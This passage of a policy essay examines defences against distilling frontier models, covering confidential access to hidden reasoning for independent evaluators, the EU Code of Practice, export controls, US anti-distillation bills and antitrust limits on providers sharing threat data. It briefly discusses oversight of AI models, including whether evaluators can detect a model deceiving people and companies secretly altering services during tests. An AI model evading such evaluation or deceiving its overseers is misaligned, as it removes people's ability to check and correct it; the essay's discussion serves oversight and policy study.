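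There is therefore a fairly strong case for hiding reasoning from the public, but not from everyone outside the company. A few evaluators bound by confidentiality could read the traces without creating a market in training data or giving the company much reason to make the traces look nice.

### Who gets access, and who decides

Anthropic already exempts some users from certain classifiers. According to its description of its safeguards, it vets them by hand, considering whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. Those criteria suit an established institute better than a student working alone. The exemptions apply to filters against dangerous uses, so an approved researcher doesn't necessarily get full reasoning traces. Lambert wants a broader programme that would give academics and non-profit researchers access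 to Fable without its restrictions on AI research, and thinks the only valid objection is the need to know who the customers are.

Companies need to vet applicants carefully, because Anthropic says that fraudsters have exploited its security research programme. But Longpre and colleagues considered company access programmes an inadequate substitute for independent research, since the company decides who may examine it. They proposed that companies instead promise a safe harbour, protecting anyone who tests in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published the same year, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need to examine a model's internals as well as its outputs, and discussed how to arrange this securely.

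Europe has since adopted a version of both ideas. The EU's Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market;
- its reasoning, if available;
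- the version with the fewest safeguards, and its reasoning.

A company must not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. It normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, and it can't train on these evaluators' tests without permission. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

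This is much more than the law has promised American researchers, but it covers few people. The chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Each company publishes its own criteria for choosing evaluators, and the code doesn't define an adequate number. A model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed is exempt. The ban on retaliation protects the evaluators a company has chosen, so it may do nothing for people who test a model from an ordinary account, the group Longpre and colleagues most wanted to protect.

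METR's work shows what a chosen evaluator can do with good access. METR read GPT-5's reasoning, though its public report left out some of the longer extracts. Sato, a METR employee, said the redactions didn't affect its conclusions. Other researchers have to take that on trust. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR read five passages left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark the conclusions that draw on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they can't fully check. But the company usually decides whether a review takes place. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report and didn't, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its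 bioweapon filters off*.

Government institutes have more standing than a non-profit, but they depend on companies and on other governments. The UK AI Security Institute had worked with Anthropic's models at several stages of development, including versions unavailable to the public. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, which only selected American organisations could use. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, as it reported that December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an American executive order also provides for companies to voluntarily show models above a classified threshold to the US government before any other trusted partner. Both arrangements affect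 who could receive full traces if companies offered them, though neither was a defence against distillation.

Secure access on the company's own computers would reduce the risk that an evaluator leaks traces or turns out to be a distiller, and the European code allows it. A recent Anthropic pilot illustrates some drawbacks, though it concerned customers' conversations and not hidden reasoning. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without receiving the raw transcripts, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Anthropic paid for the analyses and checked every result before sharing it. It says it withheld very little, only descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards. But the company knew what the researchers were asking and could see the answers first, which would be awkward for a study of whether its model deceives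 people.

Protecting evaluations from secret alterations should be easier, because it doesn't require a company to reveal anything. The company could exempt registered evaluation accounts from alterations and confirm this in writing. Some evaluators can't announce themselves because they want to test the service that ordinary customers get. For them, the company could check its records after the tests finish and disclose any alterations before the results are published. It would have to verify the evaluator's identity first, because a distiller posing as an evaluator would learn something from the disclosure, but identifying the evaluator at that stage wouldn't affect the test.

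## What the defences do to international competition

The United States limits China's access to advanced AI chips in the hope that Chinese laboratories will fall behind for lack of computing power. Distillation lets those laboratories do more with the chips they have, because training on Claude's answers gives them the benefit of computing that Anthropic paid for. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) therefore calls distillation a loophole in the export controls, and many people in Washington want defences to close it.

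### The export-control argument

Anthropic argues that much of the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories came from American models, and that people who treat this progress as proof that export controls have failed overlook its source. It adds that distilling at scale also takes advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too.

If this is right, each measure makes the other more effective. Suppose a laboratory needs *W* units of computing to build its next model and has *C* units a month. The model then takes

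$$t = \frac{W}{C}$$

months. The table uses invented numbers, and assumes that a laboratory without a teacher can make up for it with half as much computing again.

| | Computing needed | Computing per month | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 6 | 1 | 6 months |
| Distillation blocked | 9 | 1 | 9 months |
| Chips halved | 6 | 0.5 | 12 months |
| Both | 9 | 0.5 | 18 months |

Blocking distillation alone delays the laboratory by three months and halving its chips alone delays it by six, but doing both delays it by twelve. The effect disappears if the laboratory can switch to another teacher, such as an open-weight model.

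Supporters also make an argument about money. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), the Republican congressman Pat Harrigan says that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake them if the American market falters. Johnson reports no calculation behind the percentages. George Whitesides, a Democrat who sponsors the same bill, argues on safety grounds that every month of extra lead is a month to build safeguards.

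### How much of the lead depends on distillation

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped to cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The Forum's members include the companies that want protection from distillation. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has less at stake, compared open-weight models with closed ones on hacking alone. The open models were 6–10 months behind in 2025 and 4–7 months behind by the middle of 2026.

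Neither estimate separates the effect of distillation from that of better engineering or smuggled chips. Even Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, accepts that the public record doesn't show how much any one laboratory relies on distillation.

More direct evidence came in late November, after providers had been tightening their defences for several months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but hadn't. An anonymous person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu didn't immediately respond.

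The delay attributed to distillation is small so far. Zhipu had still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, about a month late, but a new American rule on chips could now push the release into 2027. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released that week, and a model of that size could easily run late for other reasons. Zhipu also says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, missing the date for GLM-5.5 may not have set the company back much.

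Moonshot expects a bigger delay if it loses its overseas computing power, with the interval between its major releases growing from six months to a year or more. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* doesn't link this estimate to distillation. Restrictions on chips therefore seem to limit both companies more than restrictions on distillation do, although the article treats the two as a joint threat.

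### Whether anyone would spend the time on safety

An American lead over China doesn't give any particular American company time to spare. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but only one month ahead of its closest American rival. It can delay a release by a month before it loses first place. If better defences extend its lead over the Chinese laboratory to nine months, it can still delay by only a month.

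Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to selected partners, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Limited releases like these hinder distillation, but Just Security points out that a Chinese laboratory might need access to only one of several comparable models. The companies would therefore have to limit access together, and competition law may forbid that.

The government could require caution instead. But the main bill against distillation, as Just Security describes it, focuses on identifying and punishing distillers and doesn't regulate how American companies use the time they gain. They could use it to test their models more thoroughly or to build the next one sooner. With a longer lead, the country as a whole would lose less by being cautious, which has some value, but I see little reason to assume that companies would spend the extra months on safety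 work.

### The case against the defences

Critics say American companies trained their models on other people's work and now object when others train on theirs. As Johnson notes, media organisations and artists are still suing those companies for using their work without permission or payment. This is a strong objection to the companies' moral claims, although someone can consistently oppose both pirated books and fraudulent accounts. It doesn't help a government judge whether the defences do any good.

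A related complaint is that words such as "attack" and "theft" describe what is often a breach of contract. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports criticism that the main American bill relies too heavily on violations of terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so they could in effect decide what the government punishes. The critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which is close to LawAI's proposal for rules against illegitimate access.

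Restrictions could also push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Harrigan believes China is choosing not to invest fully in its own AI industry because copying is so cheap. If he's right, effective defences will remove that reason. American companies might gain a year or two and then have to compete with Chinese laboratories that no longer depend on them. They would also see less of what those laboratories are doing, since much of what Anthropic knows about Zhipu's and SenseTime's projects comes from their use of Claude.

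The effect on safety cooperation is harder to judge. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power. It also says that the two heads of state have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and that China is willing to take part constructively. It doesn't make the talks conditional on the United States dropping its accusations. Full sanctions would be a more concrete obstacle, because they could stop American researchers from working with a sanctioned laboratory, even on safety.

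### What governments did in 2026

The American government has issued warnings and tightened its chip controls, but Congress hasn't passed a law against distillation. The table gives the latest known status of the main measures.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, 23 April | Promises to share information with companies, develop best practices and explore penalties | Policy since April |
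| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Would name distillers publicly and allow sanctions | Approved in committee, not law by mid-November |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Would protect companies that cooperate on AI security from competition law | Introduced 23 July |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance | Proposed in October |
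| Commerce Department chip rule | Restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries | In force since 19 November |

The day after the White House memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI called for a coordinated response that would include allied countries.

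According to Just Security, the Model Theft Act would give the government 180 days to identify distillers and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. Just Security considers this discretion useful because a threat gives a laboratory a reason to stop only if the government can withdraw it.

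Critics also worry that the public list of distillers could rest on companies' accusations without independent checks, and they want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence in each case. The September advisory is a good argument for this, since it lists models that came out after the dates when DeepSeek supposedly copied them.

The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which the full House had passed by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Model Theft Act and the government to put the laboratories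 on the Entity List for distillation.

The Commerce Department did add Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex, to that list in November, but over its ties to Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny for possibly sending Nvidia chips to China. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

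China's threats have grown slightly more specific. In July the commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" to protect China's interests, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In September it promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies. It didn't name a specific measure either time.

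### What rival companies may tell one another

A distiller who spreads requests over Claude, GPT and Gemini may look unremarkable to each provider. If the providers shared account details, they might find the same payment card or network address behind all three sets of accounts. Just Security reports that CNAS suggests sharing such details, along with patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts.

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, but the text is hard to recover from the code. By comparing codes, two providers can find out that they received an identical prompt without showing each other what their customers wrote. With an ordinary hash, changing one character of the text produces a different code, so this method works against a distiller who reuses a fixed instruction, as Alibaba did, but not against one who relays real customers'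 questions.

Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum but weren't sure how much the law allowed. Meserole's testimony suggests that they have been very cautious. He said that members had talked about how to identify distillation but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

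American competition law is strict about agreements between rivals. Courts treat some of them, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. For distillation, this has different consequences depending on what the companies do:

- Telling a rival about a fraudulent account would probably survive the rule of reason, in Just Security's view, though lawyers would have to examine each case.
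- Sharing large amounts of customer data, or information that could reveal prices, is riskier. In 2014 the government said that competition law shouldn't block the sharing of information about cyber threats, but FDD (2026) notes that it made an exception for such business details.
- Agreeing to delay or limit the release of a model could count as restricting output, which might make it illegal even if the aim was safety.

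In 2015 Congress passed a law protecting companies that share information about cybersecurity, but an article in Just Security says it doesn't cover current AI risks. The proposed Collaboration Act would cover them, and would also protect companies that coordinate delays to releases. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce the risks listed in the bill, and would have to notify the Justice Department before delaying a release. The article supports the bill, which its writers helped to develop through their organisation, the Law Reform Institute.

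Others doubt that companies need new protection from antitrust law. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies have some reason to worry, because a private suit accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

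Most of this criticism concerns agreements to slow AI development, and applies much less to sharing the details of a stolen credit card. But if one provider mistakes a start-up for a distiller and the others act on its warning, the start-up could lose access to every leading model at once. Companies that share warnings should therefore check the evidence themselves before banning anyone, and tell each other when a warning turns out to be wrong.

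### Smaller developers, excluded countries and American users of Chinese models

When providers hide their models' reasoning, small developers who train on those models' outputs get worse training data, even if they have never opened a fraudulent account. A large laboratory can make up some of the loss with reinforcement learning, but a start-up or university group may not be able to afford the computing. The obvious alternative for such a group is to train on the outputs of an open-weight model, and many of the strongest are Chinese. American defences may therefore lead some American developers to build on Chinese models.

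Smaller providers are also missing from the shared defence. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups among its members, and SpaceXAI doesn't belong to it either. A distiller whom the large companies shut out could turn to a provider that never received their warnings.

Anthropic's ban on sales to China extends to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, so a programmer in Singapore can lose access because of who owns their employer. The new chip rule reaches further by requiring licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Data centres must also investigate who owns their customers. Local companies will bear some of the cost and delay, even those with no connection to China.

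Customers in friendly countries also have reason to worry about depending on American models. The United States kept export controls on Fable and Mythos for 18 days in June, and Anthropic responded by switching Fable off worldwide. A company that had downloaded an open-weight Chinese model could have kept using it.

Some American companies have already built products on Chinese open-weight models. If the government imposed asset-blocking sanctions on the developers of those models, copies that the companies had already downloaded would keep running, but Just Security says the sanctions would still raise hard questions for the companies. It recommends that the government give them time to adjust.

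### Who gains

If the defences work, the leading American providers gain most, because customers have fewer cheap alternatives. Chinese companies with plenty of computing power may also gain an advantage over smaller Chinese rivals that relied more on distillation. The public benefits if the defences delay the spread of dangerous abilities and someone uses that time to prepare for them, but it also pays more for AI.

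If the defences fail, Chinese laboratories save money, and so do the people who use their models, including developers in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. Criminals and security services that want a capable model without safeguards also gain. The companies whose models are copied lose revenue, and may respond by keeping their best models off the open market, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Honest customers would then lose access to models that the defences were meant to make safe to sell.

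The defences could also work against small distillers but not large ones, because Alibaba can buy thousands of accounts and run extra rounds of RL, and a university group can't. American providers would then face less competition at home, while the laboratories that most worry the US government would keep copying American models at a somewhat higher price.
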